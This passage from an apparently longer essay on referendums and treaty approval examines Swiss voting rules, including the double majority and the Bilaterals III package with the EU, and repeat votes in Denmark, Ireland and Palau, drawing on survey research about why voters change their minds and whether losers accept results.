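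A reform in 1977 extended referendums to membership of international organizations. Another in 2003 added treaties with important legislative provisions, because voters could already challenge rules of that kind when parliament passed them as Swiss statutes. The government had objected that it would face a flood of referendums and lose credibility as a treaty partner. By July 2014 parliament had placed 182 treaties under the new provision, but opponents had tried to force a vote only eight times. They gathered enough signatures four times, always against agreements with the EU, and voters approved all four agreements. A trade agreement with Indonesia came closer to failing in March 2021, when just under 52 percent voted for it.

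### Results from 1920 to 2005

The table gives the Yes share of valid votes and the cantonal votes for and against. There were 22 cantonal votes until Jura became a canton in 1979.

| Date | Subject | Procedure | Yes (%) | Cantonal votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 1920 | League of Nations | Double majority, ordered by parliament | 56.3 | 11.5 to 10.5 | Yes |
| 3 December 1972 | Free trade with the European Community | Double majority, ordered by parliament | 72.5 | 22 to 0 | Yes |
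| 16 March 1986 | United Nations | Mandatory referendum | 24.3 | 0 to 23 | No |
| 6 December 1992 | European Economic Area | Double majority, ordered by parliament | 49.7 | 7 to 16 | No |
| 3 March 2002 | United Nations | Popular initiative (double majority) | 54.6 | 12 to 11 | Yes |
| 5 June 2005 | Schengen and Dublin agreements | Optional referendum | 54.6 | 11 to 12, not needed | Yes |

Switzerland would have stayed out of the League of Nations in 1920 if one more half-canton had voted No, because the cantons would have tied. According to a report by the Federal Council (Bundesrat 1920), parliament's decree on joining also required a vote of the people and the cantons before Switzerland could leave.

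The European Economic Area extends most of the EU's single market to countries outside the EU. Swiss voters rejected the treaty to join it by 1,786,708 votes to 1,762,872, according to the official result (Bundesrat 1993). If 12,000 No voters had voted Yes instead, a majority of voters would have approved the treaty, but it would almost certainly still have failed because it was five cantonal votes short of a majority of the cantons.

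### Schengen and the 55 percent rule

The Schengen Agreement abolishes routine passport checks between its members, and the Dublin system determines which country handles an asylum application. Parliament approved both in 2004 along with several other agreements with the EU. The Swiss People's Party (SVP), a right-wing party that opposes closer ties with the EU, and an allied campaign group demanded a referendum on only those two (Menzi 2010, *Die Schweiz rückt näher an die EU*). The government could ratify the other agreements without a vote.

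Opponents called Schengen an unacceptable loss of sovereignty and a step towards joining the EU. Supporters said it would help the police and keep traffic moving at the borders. On 5 June 2005, 1,477,260 people voted Yes and 1,227,042 voted No. Under Article 141, this majority of voters was enough to approve it.

The treaty would have failed if a double majority had been required. The cantonal figures from the Bundesrat (2005) show Yes majorities in ten full cantons and two half-cantons, worth 11 votes, and No majorities in ten full cantons and four half-cantons, worth 12. Lucerne voted No by 1,056 votes, so 529 voters switching from No to Yes would have reversed the canton's result.

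The Yes side did better among voters than among cantons because its support was geographically concentrated. In Zurich, Vaud and Geneva it led by a combined 187,667 votes, three quarters of its national lead, but those cantons have only 3 of the 23 cantonal votes. Most of central and eastern Switzerland voted No, including many small cantons. Uri, with 25,577 registered voters, has the same single cantonal vote as Zurich, which had 822,388.

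For this reason people usually say that a treaty on Europe needs about 55 percent of the popular vote to win a double majority. The Schengen figures give almost exactly that number. Of the cantons that voted No, Lucerne came closest to voting Yes, with 49.64 percent in favour. If support had been higher by the same amount everywhere, Lucerne would have reached 50 percent when the national result was:

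54.63 + (50 − 49.64) = 54.99 percent

This is only a rule of thumb, because the cantonal result also depends on how support is spread across the cantons. UN membership won 12 cantonal votes in 2002 with a very slightly smaller share of the popular vote than Schengen.

In theory, a far smaller minority could block a treaty. The least populous cantons that together have 11.5 votes, enough to prevent a majority of cantons, had 906,608 registered voters in 2005, or 18.7 percent of the total. If turnout were equal everywhere, bare majorities in these cantons, together about 9.4 percent of all voters, could defeat a treaty that everyone else supported. A result close to this is unlikely because the group includes Jura, Neuchâtel and Basel-Stadt, which all voted for Schengen.

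### Bilaterals III and later EU law

After rejecting the European Economic Area, Switzerland continued to deal with the EU through separate agreements, now more than a hundred. Talks on a general framework for them ended in 2021. In 2024 the two sides negotiated a new package, which the Swiss call Bilaterals III, and they signed it on 2 March 2026.

One part of the package, called "stabilization", updates existing agreements on free movement of people, transport, agriculture and other subjects. Three new agreements cover electricity, health and food safety. The Federal Council proposes four separate decisions, so that voters could accept stabilization but reject, for example, the electricity agreement. The new agreements take effect only if the stabilization part does.

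The most disputed feature is dynamic adoption, a duty to take over relevant new EU law as the EU passes it. According to the Federal Council's *Legal aspects of the Switzerland–EU package (Bilaterals III)* (2026), the competent Swiss authority would have to approve each change before it applied, and voters would decide if there were a referendum on it.

If Swiss voters reject a change to an EU rule on air transport and a joint committee cannot settle the matter, the EU can take it to an arbitral tribunal on which both sides have equal representation. If the tribunal needs an interpretation of EU law, it must ask the EU's Court of Justice. The tribunal may find that Switzerland has broken its duty to adopt the changed rule, and if the Swiss still refuse, the EU may take proportionate compensatory measures. But the changed rule does not become part of the agreement, and no Swiss court can enforce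 it.

Schengen already works by dynamic adoption, with a harsher penalty for refusal. If Switzerland rejects a relevant change, its participation in Schengen ends automatically after a certain period.

This arrangement handles the scope of an approval better than the Irish or Danish ones, because the Swiss can decide on each new obligation separately. They can refuse one, but refusal has adverse consequences that nobody can know when voting on the package. Critics in Europa-Magazin make the subtler objection that groups able to force a referendum would lose their influence over the text of laws. Parliament listens to these groups when it drafts an ordinary Swiss law, so they shape the text long before anyone votes, but EU law is already final when it reaches Switzerland.

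The objection seems right, and domestic procedure can only partly answer it. The Council of States has voted to give parliament a larger role in adopting EU law, and the National Council's foreign policy committee unanimously wants to strengthen the rights of parliament and the cantons further. The committee also voted 16 to 9 for a parliamentary office in Brussels. The office could give Swiss politicians earlier warning of new rules, but Switzerland would still have no vote on them in the EU.

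### Which majority for the package?

The Federal Council wants an optional referendum on each part of the package, so that a majority of voters would be enough. It argues that the package does not make Switzerland join a collective security organization or a supranational community, which would require a mandatory referendum under Article 140. Parliament used the same procedure for the two earlier packages, including Schengen. In 2012, 75.3 percent of voters rejected an initiative to make referendums mandatory for treaties with important legislative provisions. In a 2025 consultation, 15 of the 26 cantons favoured the optional referendum, although it gives them no vote of their own.

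Supporters of a double majority have proposed two ways to get one. The simpler way is for parliament to order one as a special case, which Swiss lawyers call a referendum "sui generis" (of its own kind). Parliament did this for the League of Nations, the 1972 free trade agreement and the European Economic Area. The Federal Council accepts that parliament may still do so if a treaty seriously interferes with the country's internal structure or fundamentally reorients its foreign policy, but says this package does neither. According to the news site cash, the Federal Office of Justice concluded that the constitution does not allow it for these agreements, even as an exception.

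The alternative is a constitutional amendment, which always needs a double majority. Article 121a of the constitution, adopted by popular vote in 2014, bars treaties that would prevent Switzerland from controlling immigration independently. The news site cash reported in May 2026 that the lawyer Stefan Schmid had told a committee of the Council of States that the new rules on free movement conflict with this article. The committee took up his suggestion of a transitional clause that would authorize ratification and exempt the stabilization agreements from the ban. The SVP (2025) argues that the package in substance also changes the constitution's article on competition.

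The Federal Council denies that there is any conflict to remove. In *‘Constitutional amendment concerning Bilaterals III’ parliamentary initiative* (2026), it says that the changes would bring in very few additional first-time immigrants. The only new right to family reunification is for relatives of registered partners, including an estimated seven to twelve children a year. The Federal Council also warns that authorizing a treaty through the constitution would be unprecedented and could set a precedent.

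The Council of States debated the question for almost four hours on 30 September 2026. Andrea Caroni, a Liberal, said a cantonal majority would strengthen the package's legitimacy and settle all constitutional doubts. Tiana Moser, a Green Liberal, called the idea pure political calculation, and Daniel Jositsch, an independent, called it a "Buebetrickli", a schoolboy's trick. The chamber rejected the optional referendum by 23 votes to 17, with 3 abstentions. It then voted for a special-case referendum by almost the same margin. It passed the constitutional amendment as well, leaving the National Council to consider both.

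The Federal Council has the better reading of the constitution. The 1999 text was written after all three precedents for a special-case referendum, yet it has no clause allowing one. The 2012 vote is weaker support for the Council's position, because that initiative would have covered a whole class of treaties, and someone could reasonably oppose it and still want a double majority for one exceptional agreement. Dynamic adoption is probably the best reason to treat this package as exceptional, since it would affect Swiss lawmaking for as long as the agreements last. But Schengen introduced the same duty, with a heavier penalty for refusing, and parliament did not require a cantonal majority for it.

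Members of parliament are also in the awkward position of choosing the required majority after reading the treaty. They know from past votes roughly how each canton feels about Europe, and polls in the summer of 2026 found that most of the public favoured the agreements. They therefore have an obvious reason to support a double majority if they want the package to fail and to oppose one if they want it to pass. An American president faces a similar temptation when choosing between the Senate and both houses of Congress, though the Swiss parliament at least has to decide in public.

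### The National Council in December 2026

The National Council's committees disagree on whether the package of agreements with the EU should go to a mandatory referendum. The political institutions committee recommended one on 16 November by 14 votes to 11, according to Blick's *Nouveau caillou dans la chaussure du paquet Suisse-UE*. Two days later the foreign policy committee, which is in charge of the package, voted 15 to 10 for an optional referendum, according to cash's *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket*. The full chamber begins six days of debate on Monday 7 December, according to RFJ's *Le National empoigne à son tour le paquet d'accords avec l'UE* (2026).

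The Swiss parliament will not finish before 2027, because the Council of States has set aside no time this winter to settle its differences with the National Council. Switzerland holds national elections in autumn 2027, so a popular vote is unlikely before 2028. The European Parliament has already consented, by 584 votes to 13 with 60 abstentions, according to Libnanews' *EU–Switzerland*.

Voters may have to consider the question of majorities separately, through the Kompass initiative, which opposes dynamic adoption and would require a double majority for international treaties. In August 2026 the Federal Council urged parliament to reject the initiative, and a vote could come in 2027 at the earliest, according to Internazionale's *Swiss government urges parliament to reject initiative opposing EU deal* (2026).

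### Popular initiatives for and against treaties

A referendum lets voters reject what parliament has approved. Through a popular initiative, 100,000 citizens can also propose a constitutional amendment, which needs a majority of both voters and cantons to pass. Parliament must declare an initiative invalid if it violates peremptory norms of international law, such as the ban on torture, but a conflict with an ordinary treaty does not invalidate it. Voters can therefore add a rule to the constitution that contradicts a treaty they approved earlier.

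In February 2014, 50.3 percent of voters and a majority of the cantons accepted an SVP initiative "against mass immigration". The resulting Article 121a called for annual limits on immigration and gave the government three years to renegotiate treaties that conflicted with them. The main one was the agreement on free movement with the EU, which voters had accepted in 2000 as part of the first package. The EU refused to negotiate about quotas.

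Switzerland did not leave the agreement. In 2015 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that it took precedence over the new article, and in 2016 parliament passed a mild law that helped local jobseekers without limiting immigration from the EU. The SVP accused parliament of ignoring the voters. The accusation had some merit, but the initiative had called for renegotiation and did not specify what should happen if the EU refused. In September 2020, 61.7 percent of voters rejected an initiative that explicitly called for ending free movement. That result is much better evidence of what voters wanted than anything parliament or the court could infer from the 2014 vote.

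Citizens can also use an initiative to demand a treaty. Supporters of UN membership did this after voters rejected it in 1986, and won in 2002. In 2024 campaigners launched an initiative that would require Switzerland to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Parliament had asked the Federal Council to sign that treaty in 2018, but it declined. The initiative would let voters and cantons overrule the Federal Council, which a referendum could not do because there is no signed treaty to vote on.

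### How a possible vote affects negotiators

Swiss negotiators know that a small group of citizens may be able to force a vote on a treaty. If parliament rejects a domestic bill, it can write another, but Kunz and Peters point out that the other side may not want to renegotiate a treaty after voters reject it. The government therefore has good reason to find out what potential opponents want and give them some of it beforehand.

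An electorate that nearly always approves treaties, like a parliament that never rejects one, may have had its influence before the vote. The wage measures in Bilaterals III are an example. Trade unions feared that easier access to the Swiss labour market would push wages down, so the Federal Council, the cantons, unions and employers agreed on fourteen measures to protect pay. The unions' and employers' support for the whole package depends partly on the fourteenth, which gives workers' representatives more protection against dismissal. The Federal Council says that the agreements do not require such measures and that it added them to make the package acceptable at home.

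Combining questions can also make a No less likely. In 2009 parliament put continuing free movement with the EU and extending it to Bulgaria and Romania in one proposal, so voters could not choose to keep the existing agreement without extending it. Since 2003 parliament has also been able to attach implementing laws to a treaty. Voters must then accept or reject both together, which prevents them from accepting a treaty and later rejecting the law needed to carry it out.

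In urgent cases the government has acted before parliament or the public could vote. In 2009 it signed an agreement, without asking parliament, to give the United States data on clients of the bank UBS. A Swiss court stopped the transfers, so the government negotiated an amended version and applied it provisionally, although parliament's committees had advised against this. Parliament approved the agreement in 2010 without submitting it to a referendum. Parliament later barred the government from acting alone to conclude treaties that qualify for an optional referendum, and gave the committees a veto over provisional application.

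## What referendum votes express, and what follows a No

After Swiss voters rejected membership of the European Economic Area in December 1992, their government looked for other ways to deal with the EU. Danish voters had rejected the Maastricht Treaty six months earlier, and they voted on it again within a year. Ireland later held second votes on the Nice and Lisbon treaties. All three second votes produced a Yes. How far each Yes authorized the treaty depends partly on why people had first voted No, which ballots do not record.

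### A verdict on the government or on the treaty

Political scientists have two main explanations of how people vote in referendums on European treaties. One is that voters care less about Europe than about national politics, so they use the referendum to reward or punish the government. Researchers call this "second-order" voting, a term from the study of European Parliament elections. The rival explanation, issue voting, is that people vote according to what they think of European integration. *Ireland's EU Referendum Experience* (O'Mahony 2009) describes a long disagreement between the two camps.

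If a No is mainly a complaint about the prime minister, a government has some excuse for holding a second vote. But the same argument applies to a Yes, though politicians seldom mention this after winning. Voters who approve a treaty because they like the government have not really judged the treaty either.

The Irish voted on the Nice Treaty twice in sixteen months, which comes close to a natural test of whether voters were judging the government. Satisfaction with the government dropped sharply between the votes, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Research on EU referendums*, but the Yes share rose by 17 points. If voters had been judging the government, the Yes share should have fallen. In the Lisbon referendums, too, the Irish government was much less popular in 2009, when it won, than in 2008, when it lost.

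John Garry, Michael Marsh and Richard Sinnott used survey data to compare how well each explanation predicted individual votes on Nice. Attitudes to Europe predicted votes better than attitudes to the government in both referendums. Views on EU enlargement, which the treaty was meant to prepare for, were a much stronger predictor the second time. The statistical models' pseudo R², a rough measure of how well they account for people's choices, was also 8 to 15 points higher in the second referendum.

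Marsh (2007) considers two ways the result could have changed. The Irish might have come to like the EU more, or they might have kept their opinions but given them different weight when voting. The surveys support the second possibility, since they show no shift in opinion large enough to outweigh the government's loss of support, although voters did feel better informed. Such data are limited, because people who have already decided to vote Yes may then tell an interviewer that they like enlargement.

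*The Puzzle of Double Referendums in the European Union* (Atikcan, 2015) summarizes Sara Hobolt's comparison of Ireland's two votes on the Nice Treaty with Denmark's two votes on Maastricht. She found that in Ireland the amount of information mattered most, because a more intensive second campaign brought out Yes supporters who had stayed at home the first time. In Denmark the kind of information mattered more, because the second campaign stressed what would happen if voters rejected the treaty again.

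Issue voting explains the French result less well. In 2005, 55 percent of French voters rejected a proposed European constitution. *Referendum Re-runs and the EU’s Commitment to Participative Democracy* (Hassett and Walsh 2012), a student conference paper, cites a survey in which 52 percent of No voters gave dissatisfaction with the country's economic and social situation as a main reason. Respondents could evidently give more than one reason, and 31 percent said they wanted to show their discontent with French politicians. Even these answers are hard to classify. Many French opponents thought the constitution would entrench free-market policies, so a voter worried about unemployment could have been protesting against the president, the text or both.

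### What the voters knew

Two Irish court rulings shape what voters hear before a referendum. In the McKenna case of 1995, the Supreme Court barred the government from spending public money on one side's campaign. In the Coughlan case, the courts required the state broadcaster to give Yes and No equal airtime, even if few elected politicians supported No. An independent public body informs voters instead, and since 2023 that body has been the Electoral Commission.

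These rules protect voters from an official campaign they paid for, but they also leave others to make the case for a treaty. O'Mahony found that in the first Nice and Lisbon campaigns the large parties largely failed to do so. Small parties and protest groups filled the space, helped by the treaties' complexity and the public's limited knowledge of the EU.

Many No voters admitted that they had not understood the question. Hassett and Walsh report that 39 percent of No voters gave this reason for Nice and 40 percent for Lisbon. A European Commission survey of about 2,000 people, taken in the days after the Lisbon vote, found only 22 percent, although lack of knowledge was still the most common reason. The figure evidently depends a good deal on how and when interviewers ask.

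Governments used such figures to justify voting again. But it is sensible to reject a treaty you don't understand, particularly if rejecting it leaves things as they are. Irish voters do this with domestic proposals too. In March 2024 they rejected constitutional amendments on the family, by 67.7 percent, and on care, by 73.9 percent, and exit polls pointed to unease about vague wording, according to Democracy International's *Global Report 2026* (2026). An uninformed Yes is a bigger problem for popular authorization because it commits the country to something, but no government has proposed a repeat vote on the grounds that too many Yes voters hadn't read the treaty.

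Campaigns can help people match their vote to their own policy preferences. Antoine Petitpas and Pascal Sciarini interviewed the same voters repeatedly during four ballot campaigns, two in Switzerland and two in California. Their 2025 results, which Democracy International summarizes, show that voters learned as the campaigns went on and became better at this matching. The Swiss learned more, probably because their parties are more involved. Some of the learning was about the policy, and some was about what a trusted party recommended.

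Following a party is a reasonable shortcut for a voter who shares its aims, but it can replace thinking about the proposal. In an experiment on a Californian initiative about online sports betting, Sciarini, Petitpas and a colleague found that people who changed their minds tended to follow their party even when the policy information supported the opposite position. A second campaign can therefore make votes easier to predict even if voters don't learn much more about the treaty.

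### When losers accept the result

A referendum gives a treaty a democratic basis only if people who voted against it accept that the result counts. *How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result* (Arnesen, 2019) describes an experiment that asked Norwegians whether the government should follow the results of imaginary referendums on joining the EU. The turnout, the size of the majority and the winning side varied. Depending on the combination, the share who said the government should follow the result ranged from a quarter to nearly everyone.

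People on the losing side were much less willing than the winners to accept the result, at every level of turnout and every margin. They also wanted a larger majority before they would treat the result as a mandate. The two sides will therefore find it hard to agree on a fair threshold, especially if they choose it after they know who won.

Similar experiments in other countries produced the same pattern. *Beyond the Ballot* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) found that turnout and margin mattered in all seven European countries it covered. There was also a bias towards the status quo. *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* (Arnesen), which uses surveys of 17,956 people in six countries, reports that people need more persuading to accept a change they oppose than to accept that things will stay as they are. On this evidence, a narrow Yes to a treaty is harder for losers to accept than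 a narrow No.

By these standards, the second results in Denmark and Ireland had a stronger claim to acceptance than the first, because each had a higher turnout and a larger majority. But participants in these experiments judged a single vote, and none had won a referendum that the government then held again.

An online experiment in Ireland in early 2019 tested how people respond to repeated losses. The 2,146 participants voted in three mock referendums and were randomly told that the majority had agreed or disagreed with them. People who lost the first vote were 1.79 points less willing to accept the result, on a seven-point scale, than people who won. Satisfaction with Irish democracy, measured before and after the votes, rose less among people who lost all three than among those who won all three, while losing once or twice made no clear difference. The votes were imaginary and took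 place within minutes of each other, so the size of the effect in real politics is uncertain.

Anger probably makes acceptance harder. In *Losers’ consent and emotions in the aftermath of the Brexit referendum*, Tilley and Hobolt found that angry losers were less likely to accept the democratic process as legitimate, and an experiment that induced anger suggested that anger was a cause. Campaigners whose victory has just been reversed have an obvious reason to be angry.

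### Why the EU asks again

An EU treaty that amends earlier ones takes effect only if every member state ratifies it, so a No in one country blocks it for all. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (de Búrca, 2011) treats this as the main reason for second votes. By contrast, Norwegians rejected membership in 1972 and 1994, and nobody outside Norway pressed them to reconsider, because the other countries could go ahead without them. The Danish No to the euro in 2000 has also stood.

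De Búrca adds that governments seem to trust referendums less than other ways of refusing a treaty. She suggests that Germany might not have faced the same pressure as Ireland if its constitutional court had blocked Lisbon. This is a guess, but it fits how European leaders responded to the Irish vote by looking for misunderstandings that better information might clear up.

The table shows how many people voted each way, to the nearest thousand.

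| Treaty | Yes, first vote | Yes, second vote | No, first vote | No, second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht (Denmark) | 1,607,000 | 1,930,000 | 1,653,000 | 1,472,000 |
| Nice (Ireland) | 453,000 | 906,000 | 529,000 | 535,000 |
| Lisbon (Ireland) | 752,000 | 1,214,000 | 862,000 | 595,000 |

### Denmark, 1992 to 1993: four opt-outs

After the Danish No, the other eleven governments refused to renegotiate the Maastricht Treaty. Seven of the eight parties in the Danish parliament then agreed on a list of demands. One of the seven, the Socialist People's Party, had campaigned for a No but now recommended a Yes.

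At a summit in Edinburgh in December 1992, the twelve governments met most of these demands in a separate decision, without changing the treaty's text. Denmark would stay out of the single currency and EU decisions with defence implications. The other two opt-outs had less immediate effect. One stated that EU citizenship would not replace Danish citizenship, something the treaty had not proposed. Under the other, Denmark would cooperate on justice and home affairs as long as the governments kept control, so this opt-out began to matter only when later treaties moved these subjects under ordinary EU law.

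Opponents complained that the treaty was unchanged, and one of their slogans was "Not a Comma is Moved". This was true of the text but misleading about Denmark's obligations. Denmark still has its own currency, and it kept its defence opt-out until voters agreed to end it in 2022.

The treaty passed in the second vote, in May 1993, with only slightly higher turnout. The Yes vote grew by much more than the total number of votes, so a fair number of people probably switched from No to Yes. Some opponents did not accept the result, and riots broke out in Copenhagen that night. Police fired on the crowd and wounded at least eleven people.

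### Ireland, 2001 to 2002: a declaration on neutrality

Irish opponents of the Nice treaty had warned that it would draw the country into a European army. In June 2002, at a summit in Seville, the Irish government declared that the treaty did not affect Ireland's military neutrality. The other governments issued a declaration agreeing with this, but neither declaration changed the treaty.

The more solid concession was in Irish law. The constitutional amendment put to voters in October 2002 contained a new clause barring Ireland from joining an EU common defence, and removing that clause would require another referendum. Although the treaty was unchanged, the new proposal gave voters a future veto on a subject that had worried many of them.

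The campaign changed more than the law did. Business groups, trade unions and other organizations campaigned for a Yes, and the parties took the vote seriously. Turnout rose by almost 15 points, and the number of Yes votes doubled while the number of No votes barely changed. Some voters may have switched sides in both directions, but it looks as though people who had stayed at home in 2001 decided the result.

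This is the best argument that the first result misrepresented the public. But it is a little convenient, because Irish law sets no minimum turnout and no one suggested that a Yes on the same turnout would have been invalid.

### Ireland, 2008 to 2009: guarantees and a commissioner

More than half the electorate voted in the first Lisbon referendum, so low turnout could not explain away the result. The Irish government took a list of concerns to its partners, and in 2008 and 2009 it obtained concessions of different kinds.

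The most substantial promise concerned the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Lisbon Treaty provided for fewer commissioners than member states from 2014, so Ireland would sometimes have had none. EU leaders promised to use a clause in the treaty that let them keep one commissioner for each country. Ireland could secure this only by approving Lisbon, because the Nice Treaty, which would otherwise have stayed in force, also required a smaller Commission.

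The leaders also adopted a decision, binding in international law, that Lisbon did not affect Irish rules on abortion, Ireland's control of its tax rates or its neutrality. They promised to turn the decision into a protocol, a legal text with the same force as the treaty, and the protocol took effect in 2014. They offered only a political declaration on workers' rights. The binding decision mostly confirmed what lawyers already thought Lisbon meant, but it was still valuable to voters who had believed the warnings about abortion. EU leaders stressed that it did not alter the treaty, since a change would have forced the other countries to ratify again.

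The financial crisis had meanwhile hit Ireland hard. The Yes campaign argued that the country needed the EU's support, with slogans such as "Ruin versus Recovery". In October 2009, two thirds of voters chose Yes. The Yes side gained about 462,000 votes, while total votes rose by only 194,000. Many people had therefore changed their minds, unless many No voters stayed at home and new voters replaced them.

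### How the second campaigns worked

Atikcan interviewed 38 campaigners from both sides, 13 in Denmark and 25 in Ireland, who described much the same sequence in all three cases. In the first campaign, the No side linked the treaty to sensitive subjects such as abortion, neutrality or the Danish currency, and the Yes side, which expected to win, had no good answer. Explaining why a fear was mistaken only kept people talking about it.

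Before the second vote, the government obtained assurances on those subjects. These assurances weakened the No side's best arguments, and the Yes side could then talk about the risks of another rejection. Irish campaigners told Atikcan that they had learned from earlier cases, including Denmark's.

The interviews took place in 2011, eighteen years after the second Danish vote, and politicians tend to remember a victory as the result of good strategy. Still, the slogans and posters from the time support the account. They also suggest that both assurances about the treaty and warnings about life without it persuaded voters, though the official results cannot show how much each contributed.

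### The French and Dutch rejections of 2005

France and the Netherlands rejected the proposed European constitution within three days of each other in 2005. In the Netherlands 61.5 percent voted No. The Dutch referendum was only advisory, but most parties had promised to respect a clear result. Spain and Luxembourg voted Yes, and several other countries cancelled their referendums.

Nobody asked the French or Dutch to vote again. EU leaders abandoned the constitution after a "period of reflection" and in 2007 agreed on the Lisbon Treaty. The new treaty dropped the word "constitution" and the clauses on a flag and an anthem, and it amended the existing treaties instead of replacing them. It kept most of the constitution's changes to how the EU makes decisions. France and the Netherlands approved Lisbon in parliament, and de Búrca notes that Ireland was the only member state to hold a referendum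 on it.

Hassett and Walsh see a double standard in this, since the EU treated the refusals of two large founding members as final and Ireland's as a problem to solve. A Danish politician made the same complaint to Atikcan, saying that a No vote is treated as the country's problem if the country is small and the EU's problem if it is big. The complaint about unequal pressure seems right, but the French and Dutch did not obviously get better treatment. The Irish could have refused Lisbon a second time, while French and Dutch voters had no direct say over a treaty that revived much of what they had rejected.

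The French government had a partial answer, because Nicolas Sarkozy said before the 2007 presidential election that he would negotiate a shorter treaty and have parliament approve it, and he won. Voters therefore knew about the plan and could have chosen someone else. But they were choosing a president, which involves many other issues, so the election is weaker evidence of their views on the treaty than the referendum was. If a government can move a rejected text to a procedure that avoids the voters, their refusal does not really bind it.

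### The Dutch vote on Ukraine in 2016

A Dutch law of 2015 let 300,000 citizens demand an advisory referendum on most newly approved laws and treaties. Campaigners used it against an EU-Ukraine association agreement on trade and political cooperation. On 6 April 2016, 61 percent of voters rejected the agreement. Turnout was 32.3 percent, just above the 30 percent needed for a valid result.

The threshold may well have helped the No side. Supporters of the agreement had to choose between voting Yes, which might lift turnout over 30 percent, and staying home in the hope that turnout would fall short. If enough of them stayed home, the result is a poor measure of how the whole electorate was divided. Denmark's rule, under which a No must win the support of 30 percent of all eligible voters, does not create this dilemma for supporters of a treaty.

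Some of the organizers said openly that they cared less about Ukraine than about the EU. *European Union Voting and the Dutch 'Double No'*, which compares the 2005 and 2016 referendums, supports the idea that many voters felt the same way. It suggests that perceived threats to identity and culture mattered in both votes, and that the contents of the proposals mattered less.

Instead of holding a second vote, the Dutch government persuaded the other EU leaders in December 2016 to adopt a binding decision stating that the EU's agreement with Ukraine did not make the country a candidate for membership, oblige anyone to defend it, give Ukrainians the right to live and work in the EU or require extra Dutch money. The Dutch parliament then approved ratification, and the agreement took full effect in September 2017. Parliament abolished the advisory referendum in 2018.

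These clarifications resembled the Irish guarantees, but Dutch voters never voted on whether they were enough. The government was within its rights, because the referendum was not binding. The clarifications covered only what this agreement required, so they did not prevent EU leaders from making Ukraine a candidate for membership in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion.

### Palau: eight votes on a compact and a nuclear ban

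Palau, a group of Pacific islands with about 15,000 people at the time, voted on a single arrangement far more often than Denmark or Ireland did. The United States had administered the islands for the United Nations since 1947. Palau's constitution, in force since 1981, banned the use, testing, storage and disposal of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in its territory unless three quarters of those voting in a referendum agreed.

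Palauans had been firm about this ban. In July 1979 about 92 percent voted for the constitution. American officials objected, and that October voters rejected a revised version without the strict ban. They approved the original again in 1980.

The government then negotiated a Compact of Free Association with the United States. Palau would govern itself and receive several hundred million dollars, while the United States would defend it and gain military rights there. The American navy refuses to say which of its ships carry nuclear weapons, so the compact conflicted with the ban.

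| Vote on the compact | Yes (%, rounded) | Share needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | 62 | 75 percent on a separate weapons question, which got about 53 | Failed |
| September 1984 | 67 | 75 percent | Failed |
| February 1986 | 72 | 75 percent | Failed |
| December 1986 | 66 | 75 percent | Failed |
| June 1987 | 68 | 75 percent | Failed |
| August 1987 | 73 | 75 percent, after courts struck down a lower threshold | Failed |
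| February 1990 | 61 | 75 percent | Failed |
| November 1993 | 68 | Simple majority | Approved |

The terms did improve. In the 1986 version, the United States promised not to use, test, store or dispose of nuclear weapons in Palau, but it kept the right to operate nuclear-capable ships and aircraft there without revealing what they carried. Palau's president declared that a simple majority was now enough for approval. The Supreme Court disagreed because ships could still bring the weapons in.

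In August 1987 the government tried to remove the obstacle with a vote to amend the constitution, then held another vote on the compact. It had put most public employees on unpaid leave that summer, citing a lack of money. After opponents sued, attackers firebombed a house and shot dead the father of a lawyer who opposed the compact, and the women who had brought the case withdrew it. They later sued again, and in 1988 the courts ruled that the government had not followed the proper procedure for the amendment.

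A valid amendment passed in November 1992 with about 62 percent of the vote. It needed a majority nationwide and majorities in three quarters of Palau's sixteen states. A year later the compact won with 68 percent, less than it had received in two of the earlier votes that failed. It took effect in October 1994.

So not many opponents had changed their minds. The main change was that the compact needed a smaller share of the vote, which the voters themselves had approved. A clear majority had wanted the compact from the start, so one can fairly say that a minority had held up the country's independence for a decade. But the constitution had promised that minority a veto over nuclear weapons. Such a promise is only as strong as the rule for amending it, and Palau's rule let 62 percent of voters remove the protection even though 73 percent had been unable to override it.

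### Are voters asked until they say Yes?

Critics of second referendums object that governments repeat a vote only when they lose. This accurately describes when EU governments ask again. French voters approved Maastricht in September 1992 by only 51 percent to 49, and nobody proposed a second vote to confirm the result. Defenders usually reply that the later question was different and that people understood it better. Both claims can be true of the same referendum, so it helps to ask what evidence would support each.

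If a second vote really asks a different question, there should be something the country must do, or no longer has to do, as a result of the change. Denmark clearly meets this test. Ireland meets it on the commissioner and the new defence clause in its constitution, but most of the other assurances explained existing terms. Such explanations can justify a second vote if many people had misread the treaty, but the only justification is then that voters understand it better.

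Voters who understand a treaty better should know more about it and vote more in line with their opinions. Research on Nice offers decent evidence of this. The Lisbon results are harder to interpret because the economy collapsed between the votes, and someone who still disliked the treaty might have voted Yes out of fear.

Interviewing the same people before and after both referendums would provide the most useful evidence. The reply would be convincing if those who switched knew that the government had fixed something they had objected to, and the charge would be if they knew no more than before and had simply decided that the government would not accept a No.

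Even then, a second Yes would not prove that most people preferred the amended treaty to what they had before. Justesen (2007), in *The Social Choice of EU Treaties*, asks whether the treaty Denmark adopted in 1993 was what most voters preferred. This is hard to tell because a referendum compares only two options, and the meaning of No can change between votes. In 1992 a Danish No could seem like a vote for the existing Community, but by 1993 many people thought it would leave Denmark isolated while the other members went ahead.

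Suppose that 57 of 100 voters say Yes to an amended treaty because the alternative is isolation, but 10 of them would rather have kept the old arrangement. If that arrangement were still available, it would win:

43 + 10 = 53 votes against 47

(The 10 is invented, and the sum assumes that all 43 No voters also prefer the old arrangement.) The Yes would still be genuine consent to the treaty in the circumstances, but it would not show that voters had come to support the treaty on its merits, and the governments asking the question had partly created those circumstances.

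The clearest test of whether voters can still refuse a treaty would be whether a government accepted a second No, but no EU country has rejected the same treaty twice. In 1993 the Danish Liberal Party warned voters that they would "Not Get Another Chance". The party meant this as a reason to vote Yes, but a promise to treat the second result as final, whichever way it went, is also voters' best protection against a third vote.

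## Changes to a treaty after approval, and withdrawal from it

A vote to approve a treaty covers only the treaty as it stands that day. When the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988, the treaty required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs, gases that destroy the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. Four years later the parties agreed to stop almost all production and use by 1996, a change that could take effect without any country ratifying it.

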